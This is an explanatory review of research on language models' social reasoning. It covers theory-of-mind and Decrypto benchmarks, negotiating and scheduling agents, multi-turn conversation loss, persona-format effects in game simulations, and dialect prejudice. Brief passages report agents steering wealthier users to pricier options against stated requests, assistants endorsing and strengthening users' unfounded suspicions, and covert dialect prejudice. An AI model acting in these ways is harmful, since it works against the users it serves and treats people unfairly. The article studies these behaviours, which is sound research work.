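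SimpleToM can also overstate a model's ability, because the main character is unaware of the problem in every story. A model that assumed everyone was always ignorant, as some OpenAI reasoning models tended to do on the reworded ToMi stories, would get every question right. A model that does well should therefore also be tested on versions in which Mary has been told about the mold, to check that its answers change.

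### Bringing about a belief

GPT-5 showed little sign of a gap between inferring beliefs and acting on them when the task itself was about beliefs, and it outscored people in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. The paper reversed the usual false-belief task by giving the model a belief to create, rather than a story from which to infer one. For example, the model had to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she is elsewhere, by moving people and objects between rooms. It could let Liam see Ava in the break room, send him out and then move her.

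Each task had a matching version in which the model read a finished story and answered questions about it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the odds of passing a false-belief task by acting were about an eighth of the odds of passing the question version. At that ratio, a model that passed 90% of the question versions would pass about 53% of the action versions. For GPT-5, the researchers could not confirm any difference between the two.

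GPT-5's results probably differ between the two tasks because the planning goals state which beliefs matter, whereas the question about Mary's next move requires the model to notice that her knowledge is relevant. Ordinary requests are more like the question about Mary.

The comparison with people is approximate, because the 40 participants dragged figures around a screen while the models worked in text. GPT-5's success varied more than the participants' did between settings such as a hospital, a hotel and a wedding reception, although the underlying tasks were identical.

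### Decrypto

The characters in those rooms do nothing unless the model moves them, whereas real partners draw their own conclusions. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) tests how models deal with such partners, using a board game about secret words.

Alice and Bob share four numbered keywords, for example 1 star, 2 jazz, 3 thunder and 4 plane. Each turn, Alice draws a three-digit code, such as 2-3-4, and gives a public hint for each digit, such as "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Bob guesses the code, and so does Eve, an eavesdropper who has not seen the keywords. Everyone then learns the code. If the hints for digit 3 have included "lightning" and "Zeus", Eve can work out that its keyword relates to storms. She wins once she has guessed two codes or Bob has missed two. If neither happens within eight turns, Alice and Bob win.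 Alice therefore needs hints that are clear to Bob but not to Eve.

Lupu and colleagues compared language models with two programs that do no reasoning about other players. One program used GloVe and the other Word2Vec, which are sets of word embeddings, lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. A program playing Alice draws its hints from the 16 nouns closest to each keyword, and one playing Bob assigns each hint to the nearest keyword. Teams of these programs outplayed every team of language models in the main trials, which included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and a 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

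The programs were useless with human partners. Lupu and colleagues recorded ten games in which two people played against Llama 3.1 70B as Eve. They then replayed the games with the same human hints and guesses by Eve, but with a program or a language model as Bob.

| Bob | Missed codes (at most 20) | Games won | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 11 | 40% | 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 12.7 | 16.7% | 6.6 |
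| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3.3% | 5.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 6.7% | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.7 | 3.3% | 4.7 |
| GloVe program | 20 | 0% | 3.1 |
| Word2Vec program | 20 | 0% | 2.7 |

Ten games is a very small sample, and the replays favored the original human Bobs. The human Alices could see their partners' earlier guesses and adjust later hints to suit them, but they could not adjust to a model that replaced Bob in the replay. Still, that advantage alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as GPT-4o's.

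### Unfamiliar partners

A new partner is difficult because it creates a concept shift for any listener that ignores who is speaking, as the two programs show. GloVe ranks "oil" as the 50th closest noun to "fire", while Word2Vec does not place it among the closest thousand. A GloVe program choosing from its 50 nearest words could offer "oil" as a hint for "fire", and a Word2Vec partner would be unable to interpret it. When the programs chose from more than 128 words per keyword, mixed teams lost most games through misunderstandings, though each program still coordinated very well with a copy of itself.

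Researchers who train game-playing agents by reinforcement learning encountered this problem before language models were common. Lupu and colleagues note that it can be extremely hard to train agents to cooperate with new partners, even with unlimited practice at the game. Two agents that learn together can develop private conventions that work perfectly for that pair but fail when one agent is replaced.

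The language models did not have this trouble with one another. They did about as well with a different model as with a copy of themselves, perhaps because they had learned from much the same text. The model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 did best with other language models but fell behind GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B when interpreting human hints. Testing models only with other models can therefore rank them wrongly for work with people.

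Extra training on theory-of-mind questions did not help either. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on them survived an average of 2.5 turns with human partners, compared with 3.0 for the original.

Reasoning models were better as eavesdroppers. Against the human pairs, DeepSeek-R1 intercepted 15 codes, GPT-4o 10 and Llama 3.1 70B about 8. An eavesdropper can do well by finding patterns in past hints, but a decoder has to understand what a particular person meant by a new hint.

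### Did newer models get worse?

Lupu and colleagues also built theory-of-mind tests into the game, including one adapted from the Smarties task. Eve first guesses the keywords and gets them wrong. In a separate prompt, she learns the real keywords and has to say what she previously thought they were, or what another eavesdropper would think. Most models did well when any answer except the real keywords counted as correct, but none exceeded 10% when the answer had to match Eve's original guess. The stricter standard seems too harsh to measure false belief, because the prompts were independent and a model had to reconstruct its own mistaken guess without having seen it.

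In the other, more revealing test, Alice gives her hints and then predicts what Eve will guess. Eve found the code on about 52% of turns, but every model except Llama 3.1 70B predicted that she would find it on nearly every turn. They did so even on the first turn, when Eve has no previous hints and only a 1 in 24 chance of guessing the code. Stressing in the prompt that Eve did not know the keywords made no difference. These models treated their private information as common knowledge. They also failed to act on their predictions, since Alice should choose different hints if she predicts that Eve will crack the code.

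Lupu and colleagues conclude from these tests that reasoning models such as o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are significantly worse than older models at some theory-of-mind tasks. The older model in that comparison is mainly Llama 3.1 70B. It led only slightly on the lenient Smarties questions, and it predicted Eve's actual guess less accurately than the others. However, an Alice who always names the real code will be right 52% of the time without considering Eve, so a model can gain accuracy by making the mistake the test is meant to detect. Llama's more realistic expectations are better evidence, and they support the narrow conclusion that several newer models failed to set aside what they knew. They do not show a general decline, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the best partner for people.

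The lay summary of the 2026 conference version of *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* compares the models' gaps to those of children under five. The comparison is loose because children who fail the Smarties task say they knew the real contents all along, whereas most of the models avoided the equivalent mistake.

### Players who lie

Decrypto's players hide information but have no chance to lie about it, whereas Avalon is mostly about lying. The version in *AVCORP* (2026) has three Good players and two Evil ones, who keep their allegiance secret. Good players share evidence, and Evil players make it up. Teams go on quests, and the first side to win three wins the game.

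Part of the reasoning is ordinary probability. A Good player who knows only her own side faces four others, two of them Evil, which gives six possible Evil pairs. Suppose A and B go on a quest and it fails, which can happen only if at least one of them is Evil. That rules out the pair C and D and leaves five. A belongs to three of those five, so the probability that A is Evil rises from 50% to 60%. Deciding how much to change this figure when A blames B is harder.

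Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, found that the largest reasoning models play Avalon well but need a great deal of computation. Smaller models trained to imitate them were fast enough for live play but did much worse. The researchers instead used a separate probabilistic model to track who is likely to be Evil and a language model to handle the conversation. This division targets the knowing–doing gap directly, because the beliefs no longer depend on how the language model happens to approach each question. It is practical in Avalon because the game has a short, fixed list of possible allegiances, which an office dispute does not.

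### Scheduling and bargaining for a user

AI agents already manage calendars and make purchases for people, which often means dealing with someone whose interests differ from the user's. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tests agents in two such situations. In the first, another person's agent requests a meeting, and the times that suit the user best suit the other person least. In the second, the agent buys a product from a seller, where the buyer has a private maximum price and the seller has a private minimum.

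For purchases, the score for the outcome is the buyer's share of the available gain:

outcome = (buyer's limit − price) / (buyer's limit − seller's limit).

If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, an agent that buys at $98 scores 2/40, or 0.05. Because an agent can get a good outcome by luck, such as when the other side opens with a good offer, Microsoft also scores diligence, the share of decisions that match those of a simple, competent negotiator who checks the facts, opens with a favorable proposal and concedes slowly.

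Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on booking meetings and buying in a marketplace. All four nearly always booked the meeting or closed the deal, but they scored at or near zero in the marketplace because they gave away almost all of the gain from the deal. GPT-4.1 bargained carelessly and got poor prices in 95% of its purchases. The other three bargained diligently but still got poor prices about 90% of the time. Instructions to consult every source and push for the best result helped GPT-5.4 most, raising its score by 0.12 for purchases and 0.21 for meetings.

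Two equally good negotiators would tend to split the gain and score about 0.5, so a perfect score is not a realistic target. Scores near zero are still very poor, but the agents' lack of skill may be only part of the reason. Gemini 3 Flash played the seller in every test, and it took nearly all the gain even when the buyer was another copy of the same model. The seller always made the first offer, at a price above the buyer's limit, which probably gave it an advantage that explains part of the result. Letting the buyer make the first offer in some tests would show how much.

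The models did better at scheduling. GPT-4.1 combined a good outcome with a diligent process in 63% of tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash in 90%, where "good" means an outcome score of at least 0.5. Microsoft also reports that the average outcome score for meetings was below 0.5. For Gemini, both results can be true only if nearly all its good outcomes scored close to 0.5, or if the two figures come from different prompts.

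The agents received the user's preferences over meeting times at the start, so a bad meeting time was a failure to act on those preferences, not to infer them. Good advocacy depends on relationships, which the scores don't measure. Microsoft acknowledges that pushing hard for the best slot may be unwise when the other person is a senior executive.

Agents can also act on an inference when they shouldn't. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) gave 13 agents access to personal information, such as a user's email, and asked them to choose flights, health insurance or graduate programs. Eight of them systematically chose more expensive options for wealthier users than for others who made the same request. Some did so even when users had asked for the cheapest option, which made any inference about their wealth irrelevant. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the largest effect, and more capable models were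 not generally better.

### One side of the story

Many people ask chatbots about conflicts at work or at home, and the chatbot gets only one person's account. Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (November 2026) describes a test of this situation. The researchers give one simulated character a hidden motive and let it interact with others, including a character who represents the user. The user's character then tells an assistant what happened, and the assistant has to infer the motive. Since the researchers chose the motive, they can mark the answer without asking anyone's opinion.

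Google tested 12 models and released more than 20,000 examples, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (2026). The models were clearly more accurate when they could observe events directly than when they relied on the user's account. Their accuracy fell further when that account was biased, and they sometimes endorsed and strengthened unfounded suspicions. They also tended to need more detail than people to reach the right conclusion.

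Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because an account leaves things out. What a good listener can do is allow for the person giving it. Suppose a user complains that a colleague keeps picking on her, and 20% of colleagues who criticize someone's work are hostile while the rest mean to help. Users make this complaint about 90% of hostile colleagues. An even-handed user also makes it about 10% of helpful ones, so the probability that the colleague is hostile is

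(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 69%.

An insecure user makes the same complaint about 60% of helpful colleagues, and the probability falls to

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 27%.

Both users say the same thing, but the assistant should believe the first and gently question the second. If it assumes every user's account is balanced, it will confirm the fears of the users who most need a second opinion.

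Using simulated characters makes the scoring objective, but a model given a hidden motive may not act on it convincingly, in which case no listener could infer it. Scores were better with direct observation, which indicates that the characters' behavior did carry some evidence of their motives. These scores don't show whether the characters behaved like real colleagues.

An assistant that doubts an account can ask questions, and Google's test allowed this. According to 凤凰网, longer conversations did not reliably help. The models tended to stick to what they had already said, and could grow more committed to a mistaken first impression as the conversation went on.

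## What happens when people explain themselves bit by bit?

A mistaken first impression can also lead a system to handle an ordinary request badly if the user gives the details a few at a time. In a sharded conversation, researchers split a complete instruction into pieces and reveal them over several turns. Together the pieces contain the same information as the original, so a system with good surface invariance should do about as well either way, but language models do much worse when the instruction is split.

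### One problem in four messages

Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. Eight melt each hour, so his pile grows by 12 an hour and he needs 60 / 12 = 5 hours. Suppose a user spreads this problem over four messages. The first asks how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight, the second gives his speed, the third gives his target and the fourth mentions the melting.

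After the second message, an assistant cannot know the answer and would do best to ask how many snowballs Jay needs. If it assumes 40, it will answer 2 hours. The third message lets it correct this to 3 hours, which is right given what it has been told so far. The fourth message changes how fast the pile grows, so the assistant should redo the calculation from the start. An assistant that only adjusts its last answer may work out that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours, add 1.2 hours to replace them and answer 4.2 hours. That is wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra time.

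Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) used this problem as an example in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, with a fifth message that only mentions Jay's sister. They first released the study in 2025 and tested 15 models of the time, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The six tasks were writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, writing captions for tables and summarizing documents.

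GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. It had the complete instruction and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing the piece that best fitted the conversation, such as one that answered the assistant's question. Nobody told the assistant that more information was coming. The researchers ran each instruction ten times per model and condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. They scored the assistant on its best answer at any point, so it had more chances than when it received the whole instruction at once.

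### Rewording or gradual disclosure?

Splitting an instruction also means rephrasing it, and the rephrasing alone could lower scores. Laban and colleagues therefore gave models the original instruction, all the pieces as a bulleted list in one message, or the pieces one at a time. With the list, models kept 95.1% of their performance on the original instruction on average, compared with about 61% when the pieces came one at a time.

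The researchers had discarded any instruction for which the list scored below 80% of the original in trial runs. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the 95.1% therefore doesn't measure how much harm rewording does in general.

The study reports that scores fell from 90% to 65% and that the average drop was 39%. The first is a loss of 25 percentage points, or 28% of the original score, so the two figures must come from different calculations. To get 39%, the researchers calculated the share of its score that each model lost on each task, then averaged those shares.

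| Task | Original | List | One piece at a time | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 | 24.0 | 24.8% |
| Database | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 | 47.0 | 50.5% |
| Software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 | 31.8 | 33.6% |
| Captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 | 26.0 | 47.6% |
| Arithmetic | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 | 21.0 | 22.9% |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 | 13.2 | 49.8% |

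GPT-4.1 lost an average of 27 points per task, and an average of 38% of its original score. The summary task accounts for much of the difference between these figures, because a loss of 13 points halved an already low score. No model averaged more than 79% across all six tasks with the original instructions, so the fall from 90% to 65% probably describes the tasks on which models scored well.

Explaining a task bit by bit causes problems when a new piece changes the whole answer, even if there are only two messages. On a set of complex instructions, GPT-4o's results varied far more between runs when an instruction came in two pieces than when it came in one. Long conversations are not a problem in themselves. When GPT-4o translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, it did no worse than with the whole text, because it could translate each part separately.

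### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average can mean that a model has become incapable of some tasks, or that it succeeds at the same tasks less consistently. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times, scored each run from 0 to 100, and defined

aptitude = the 90th percentile of the scores,

unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile.

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is the difference between its scores on a good run and a bad one. Both are averages over all instructions. Suppose there are ten instructions, and each run scores either 100 (right) or 0 (wrong).

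| Results over ten runs per instruction | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine instructions always right, one always wrong | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Six always right, four always wrong | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Three right in 6 runs, six right in 7 runs, one always wrong | 60 | 90 | 90 |

If the first row describes a model that receives complete instructions, the other two show different ways its average could fall to 60. In the second row it can no longer do three of the nine tasks, while in the third it can still do all nine, but not every time.

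The real results looked more like the third row. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. With the same instruction, a model's good runs scored about 50 points higher than its bad ones. More capable models were more reliable with complete instructions, but this advantage disappeared when the instructions came one piece at a time.

The small fall in aptitude is partly due to how aptitude is defined. On a task where answers are either right or wrong, a model that succeeds in two runs out of ten still has an aptitude of 100, even though a user who asks once would probably get a wrong answer.

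Making a model less random does little to make it more reliable when instructions arrive bit by bit. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model picks its most likely next word, cut GPT-4o's unreliability with complete instructions from 17.8 points to 2.8. In sharded conversations, unreliability stayed at about 30 points, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Small variations remain at that setting, and a difference of one word early on can lead to a different conversation.

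### Do newer models still have the problem?

The machine-learning conference ICLR gave the study one of its two Outstanding Paper awards in 2026. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge concerns about the age of the study's models but consider its conclusions still relevant to the best models.

By February 2026, Laban's team had repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop had narrowed from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the 33% as a drop from the score with the single-message list, whereas the 39% is a drop from the score with the original instruction. Measured from the list, the older drop would have been about 36%.

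Later studies also found losses, but their sizes varied widely. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the six tasks in September 2026 with five models and scored only the final answer. The losses were 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. The models ranked differently on complete instructions, where Grok 4.5 came first. Luna lost about 6 points less than GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

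Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, found a much larger loss for GPT-5.2. Its average on four tasks fell from about 91% to 48.5%, while the older and weaker GPT-4o-mini fell from 86.9% to 53.6%. (The study gives GPT-5.2's first average as 92.7%, but its four task scores average 91.1%.)

A third study, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026), gave ten models questions that require several facts, along with passages from a search system, in 1.5 million conversations. Scores fell by 11.7% on average, and unreliability rose by 47%. Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7 points, while the stronger GPT-5.6 Luna lost 5.4, but Gemma's unreliability nearly doubled.

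Rewording the question also mattered more than spreading it over several turns in this study. Without a search system, models lost 2.5 points when the question was reworded as a list and another 1.5 when it was spread over several turns, for a total of 4.0. A search method that matches exact words lost 11.7 points from rewording alone, then regained 5.2 when the pieces came separately, because each message gave it another chance to find the right passage. A product that searches for information can therefore fail before its language model processes any text. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so how large the problem is in those models is unknown.

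### Premature answers

Laban and colleagues suspected that models answer too soon. On the Python and arithmetic tasks, they grouped conversations by when the model first attempted a complete answer. Scores averaged 30.9% when that attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4% when it came in the last fifth. The pattern was broadly the same for all 15 models.

The comparison doesn't prove that answering early causes failure, because some instructions may both lead a model to answer early and be harder to get right. The researchers could not make the comparison on the other four tasks, because models usually attempted an answer in their first reply.

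The scores of the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 fell about as much as those of the other models, and their replies were 33% longer on average. On five of the six tasks, longer replies were associated with lower scores, perhaps because they contain more assumptions that the model later treats as things the user said.

### Misread intentions

Liu and colleagues argue that it is sensible for a model to guess early, giving a provisional answer that would suit a typical user, because training rewards helpfulness and often penalizes evasive replies. They think the trouble begins when the model misreads the user's next message. The simulated users rarely correct a wrong answer and just supply the next fact, which the model may take as approval of what it has done so far.

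They divide the model's performance into two parts:

P(R|C) = Σ_I P(R|I) P(I|C).

C is the conversation so far, I is something the user might want, and R is the response. P(R|I) describes how well the model carries out a request it has understood, and P(I|C) describes how well it works out what the request is. Models do well with complete instructions, so Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to P(I|C).

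To fix the problem, they placed a second language model, the mediator, between user and assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, following rules drawn from a few failed conversations and the matching successful prompts. One rule is to assume that users are not satisfied with a solution unless they have explicitly approved it. The mediator raised GPT-5.2's average from 48.5% to 72.6% and DeepSeek V3.2's, in reasoning mode, from 60.8% to 81.9%. GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 53.6% to 73.9% with the mediator, but only to 56.5% with a memory tool that stores and retrieves facts. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the problem.

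Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models and better training cannot solve the problem, because the conversation lacks information about what the user wants. That information is missing from the first few messages, but the user has revealed everything by the last one. The mediator succeeds using the same conversation, so the conversation must contain most of what the assistant needs.

Their experiment also does not show whether misread intent is the cause. The mediator clarifies the request, but it also lets the assistant start over without its earlier replies, so either change could explain the improvement.

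### The model's own earlier replies

An experiment by Laban and colleagues suggests that the earlier conversation makes GPT-4o's answers worse even once it has all the information it needs. After a conversation had failed, they told GPT-4o that its answers were wrong and restated every piece of the instructions in one last message. Its average score on four tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, but it scored 90.9% when it received the same list at the start of a new conversation. Parts of old guesses also seem to remain in correct answers, since correct Python programs were 27% longer when the instructions came in pieces than when they came all at once.

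Li and colleagues tested the effect of the earlier replies directly. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, this raised the average score by only 2.7 points, about a seventh of the average loss.

That small average combines large gains and large losses. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the change corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 22.3 points for software tools and fell by 13.3 for Python, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program contain useful work. Four of the models improved on average, while DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points.

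The experiment may underestimate the harm that earlier replies do. Identical acknowledgments in a row are unusual in a conversation, and they could lead a model to acknowledge the last message too instead of solving the problem.

Li and colleagues also took 237 conversations that had gone badly, replaced one reply at a time, and let the model continue from there. In 63.7% of the conversations, replacing at least one of the replies improved the final score. This percentage somewhat overstates the benefit, because each conversation had about six replies to try, and rerunning a conversation can alone change the result. In a smaller control with Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply still beat simply rerunning the conversation by 8.5 points on average. The harmful replies could be almost anywhere in a conversation, so deleting the oldest or newest replies would not reliably remove them.

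Early guesses therefore make later answers worse, but the replies containing them account for only part of the loss. Much of the rest may come from having to piece together a request from scattered messages, which would also explain why the mediator helps.

### Follow-up questions from real patients

The simulated users in these studies know exactly what they want from the start and always reveal all of it, but patients often don't. Munnangi and Savage (2026), in *ThReadMed-QA*, collected 2,437 exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified medical professionals answer questions. They gave five models the patients' questions from 238 of these exchanges, one at a time, and had GPT-4o compare each answer with the professional's.

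GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question, 64.3 after one follow-up and 59.0 after two. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell further, from 72.3 to 47.3 after two follow-ups. All five models did significantly worse on the third question than on the first.

Unlike a sharded conversation, this test has no single-message version of the same task, so the later questions may simply be harder. Patients often write again because the first answer left something unclear or frightened them. Some follow-ups contain no question, only a remark such as "That makes sense", and the doctor may respond by adding a safety warning. To score well, a model has to give the same warning without being asked.

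Munnangi and Savage tested whether the models' own mistakes caused the decline by replacing the models' earlier replies with the doctors'. GPT-5's score on the third question fell further, from 59.0 to 50.0. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B also did worse, and only Claude Haiku clearly improved. The researchers conclude that harder questions are the main cause of the decline.

However, the model may have imitated the brevity of the doctors' replies, which averaged 62 words, compared with 386 for GPT-5's. Shorter answers would have had less room for the warnings and recommendations that the scoring required. The length of the model's answers in this condition would help show whether this happened.

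GPT-5 was also more likely to be wrong after a wrong answer (38.6% of the time) than after a fully correct one (6.3%). One error may have led to the next, but a difficult case would produce the same pattern even if earlier answers had no effect on later ones.

### When users change their minds

People also take things back. If Jay's friend first says he wants 60 snowballs and later says 80, the assistant should drop the first number. This calls for world responsiveness as well as surface invariance, because the new message changes the right answer.

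Standard sharded conversations don't include users revising their requests. Laban and colleagues wrote the pieces so that all but the first could come in any order without changing the task. Order matters once a user revises a request, because "60, then 80" and "80, then 60" require different answers. A bulleted list of everything the user has said would then contain contradictions, so restating every message would no longer be a safe remedy.

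*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tests models with users who clarify, reject or revise a request in four domains, and compares each conversation with a matching single message. Leading models did worse in conversation, and the loss could persist or grow as the conversation went on. According to The Decoder, Laban expects performance to drop more when users change their minds than it did in the original test.

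### Do models ask for clarification?

An assistant could avoid many bad guesses by asking a question, but models seldom do. Laban and colleagues cite an analysis of conversation logs in which people were 15 times more likely than language models to ask follow-up questions. Waiting for users to volunteer the details is unreliable. In another study they cite, people who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat revealed all of it only 34% of the time.

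Telling a model that it can ask for clarification makes little difference. Laban and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4o's instructions saying that the user might not provide everything at once and that it could ask for clarification. Its average on four tasks rose from 59.1% to 60.2%. Training has a larger effect. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that rewarding a model for withholding an answer when it lacked information raised its score in sharded conversations from 62.6% to 75.1%.

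A model that asked about every missing detail would be tiresome, and Liu and colleagues point out that users usually expect an immediate answer. Let p be the probability that a guess is right, L the cost of a wrong guess, and c the cost to the user of answering a question. If the question would settle the matter, asking is better when

(1 − p) × L > c.

If the assistant has a 70% chance of guessing right, asking a question is worthwhile when a wrong guess would cause more than about three times as much trouble as answering the question. A wrong guess causes little trouble when the assistant can abandon it as soon as the user says more. If the guess distorts later answers, it causes more trouble, and the assistant should ask even when it is fairly confident.

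## Does behaviour change when only the wording or the speaker changes?

Changing the layout of a single message can affect a model as much as spreading a request over several messages. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a language model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. The payoffs were the same as in the test with hospital supplies: each player got 3 points a round if both cooperated, and a player that defected alone got 5. Both copies had the same persona, a short description of the character to play, with instructions to maximize their long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit and stay competitive. The researchers wrote this persona as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table, and ran each version 30 times.

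GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted persona than with the prose one. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. A fuller study from October 2026 by Ye, Cao and colleagues, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gives the change in cooperation for both alternatives to prose, in percentage points:

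| Model | Bullets instead of prose | Table instead of prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The wording differed slightly between layouts. The prose persona ends with "while staying competitive", but the bullets make this a separate instruction, "Stay strategic and competitive", which could encourage defection. The table has the same instructions as the bullets, yet GPT-5.2 cooperated 97% of the time with the table and 23% with the bullets, so layout must explain most of that gap. No layout was safe for every model. The table hardly affected GPT-5.2 but lowered Gemini's cooperation rate by 36 points.

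The format of the agents' memory mattered much less. The researchers presented the history of play as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics, and GPT-5.2's cooperation varied by at most 6.2 points. They could not confirm an effect of format on the other three models, although the largest estimate for Gemini was 13.8 points. Describing the two moves in moral terms, as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person, raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points.

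### How small differences grow

Repeated play can magnify a slight difference in agents' inclinations. Suppose two agents cooperate until one of them defects, after which both defect for the rest of the game. If each has a 1% chance per round of defecting unprovoked, they will cooperate about 91% of the time over ten rounds. If the chance is 20%, they will cooperate about 22% of the time. In a single round they would cooperate 99% and 80% of the time, so retaliation widens the gap from 19 percentage points to 69.

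To look for this effect, Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four simple programs. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random and one copied its opponent's last move. Switching from prose to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against these programs, compared with 75 when it played a copy of itself. Playing a copy instead of the programs also increased the change from 32 to 78 points for Claude Haiku and from 7 to 36 for Gemini, but reduced it from 10 to 1 for DeepSeek.

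Testing a model against a copy of itself can also hide its sensitivity to how its persona is written. Against the program that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with a table persona than with a prose one, which is exactly the difference between always exploiting that program and never exploiting it. Yet two GPT-5.2 agents with table personas almost always cooperated with each other.

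Part of the growth may come from the prompts rather than from repeated interaction, because the comparison changes what the agents know as well as whom they play. Agents facing a program were told that their opponent followed an unknown fixed policy. Agents facing a copy were told that the other player was a model with the same prompt framing, which gave them some reason to expect it to choose as they did.

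The layout of agents' profiles also affected a larger simulation. In the October study, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation spent 15 rounds posting, replying and sharing on a social network. Switching the profiles from bullet points to prose made GPT-5.2 agents respond to agents from other camps 5.15 percentage points more often, but made DeepSeek V4 Flash agents do so 7.35 points less often.

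### Should simulated societies need robustness audits?

Researchers use simulations like these to study how opinions spread and to test rules for content moderation or public health. Ye and colleagues argue that the conclusions drawn from a simulation should be no stronger than the checks behind it. In their view, a simulation used to suggest hypotheses needs modest checks, one used to explain a social process needs more, and one used to inform policy needs the most.

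In the proposed audit, researchers state their claim and decide in advance which changes ought to affect it. If changing the layout of a persona overturns the result, the claim depends on an arbitrary implementation detail. Other changes, such as those to the starting network, are supposed to matter. When that network had few links between like-minded agents, 46% of interactions stayed within a camp, compared with 54% in two networks with more such links. This difference limits the conditions under which the simulation produces an echo chamber, but it is not a fault in the simulation.

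All empirical methods are sensitive to design choices. Surveys depend on sampling and measurement, and conventional simulations on their starting values. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that other fields have routine checks for it, such as repeating an analysis under many reasonable sets of choices. Simulations built on language models need their own checks, because a prompt can vary in countless ways and researchers cannot tell by reading it which variations will matter.

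The reply is convincing, and the team's own results support it. In the position paper, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five raised a measure of clustering (0 means agents mix at random) from 0.247 to 0.277. In the October study, the same change made a difference of only 0.001.

Critics might also say that language models are not people, so no amount of checking can make their behavior evidence about human society. Ye and colleagues answer that researchers already use these simulations to test policies, and that a claim that survives an audit deserves more weight than one that doesn't, though less than evidence from human subjects. An audit cannot show that a simulation is realistic, because the simulation could give the same result under every layout and still be wrong about people.

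### Dialect

Wording can also reveal who is speaking. Sociolinguists have long played people recordings in different dialects and asked them to judge the speakers. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann et al., 2024) adapted this method for language models, using texts in African American English and Standard American English. The models associated the African American English texts with more negative traits, such as "dirty" and "lazy", and showed similar prejudice when predicting employability and criminality.

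When a prompt named the speaker's race, the same models were comparatively positive about African Americans. The contrast was greatest in newer models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This training may have taught them to avoid open prejudice without removing the underlying association.

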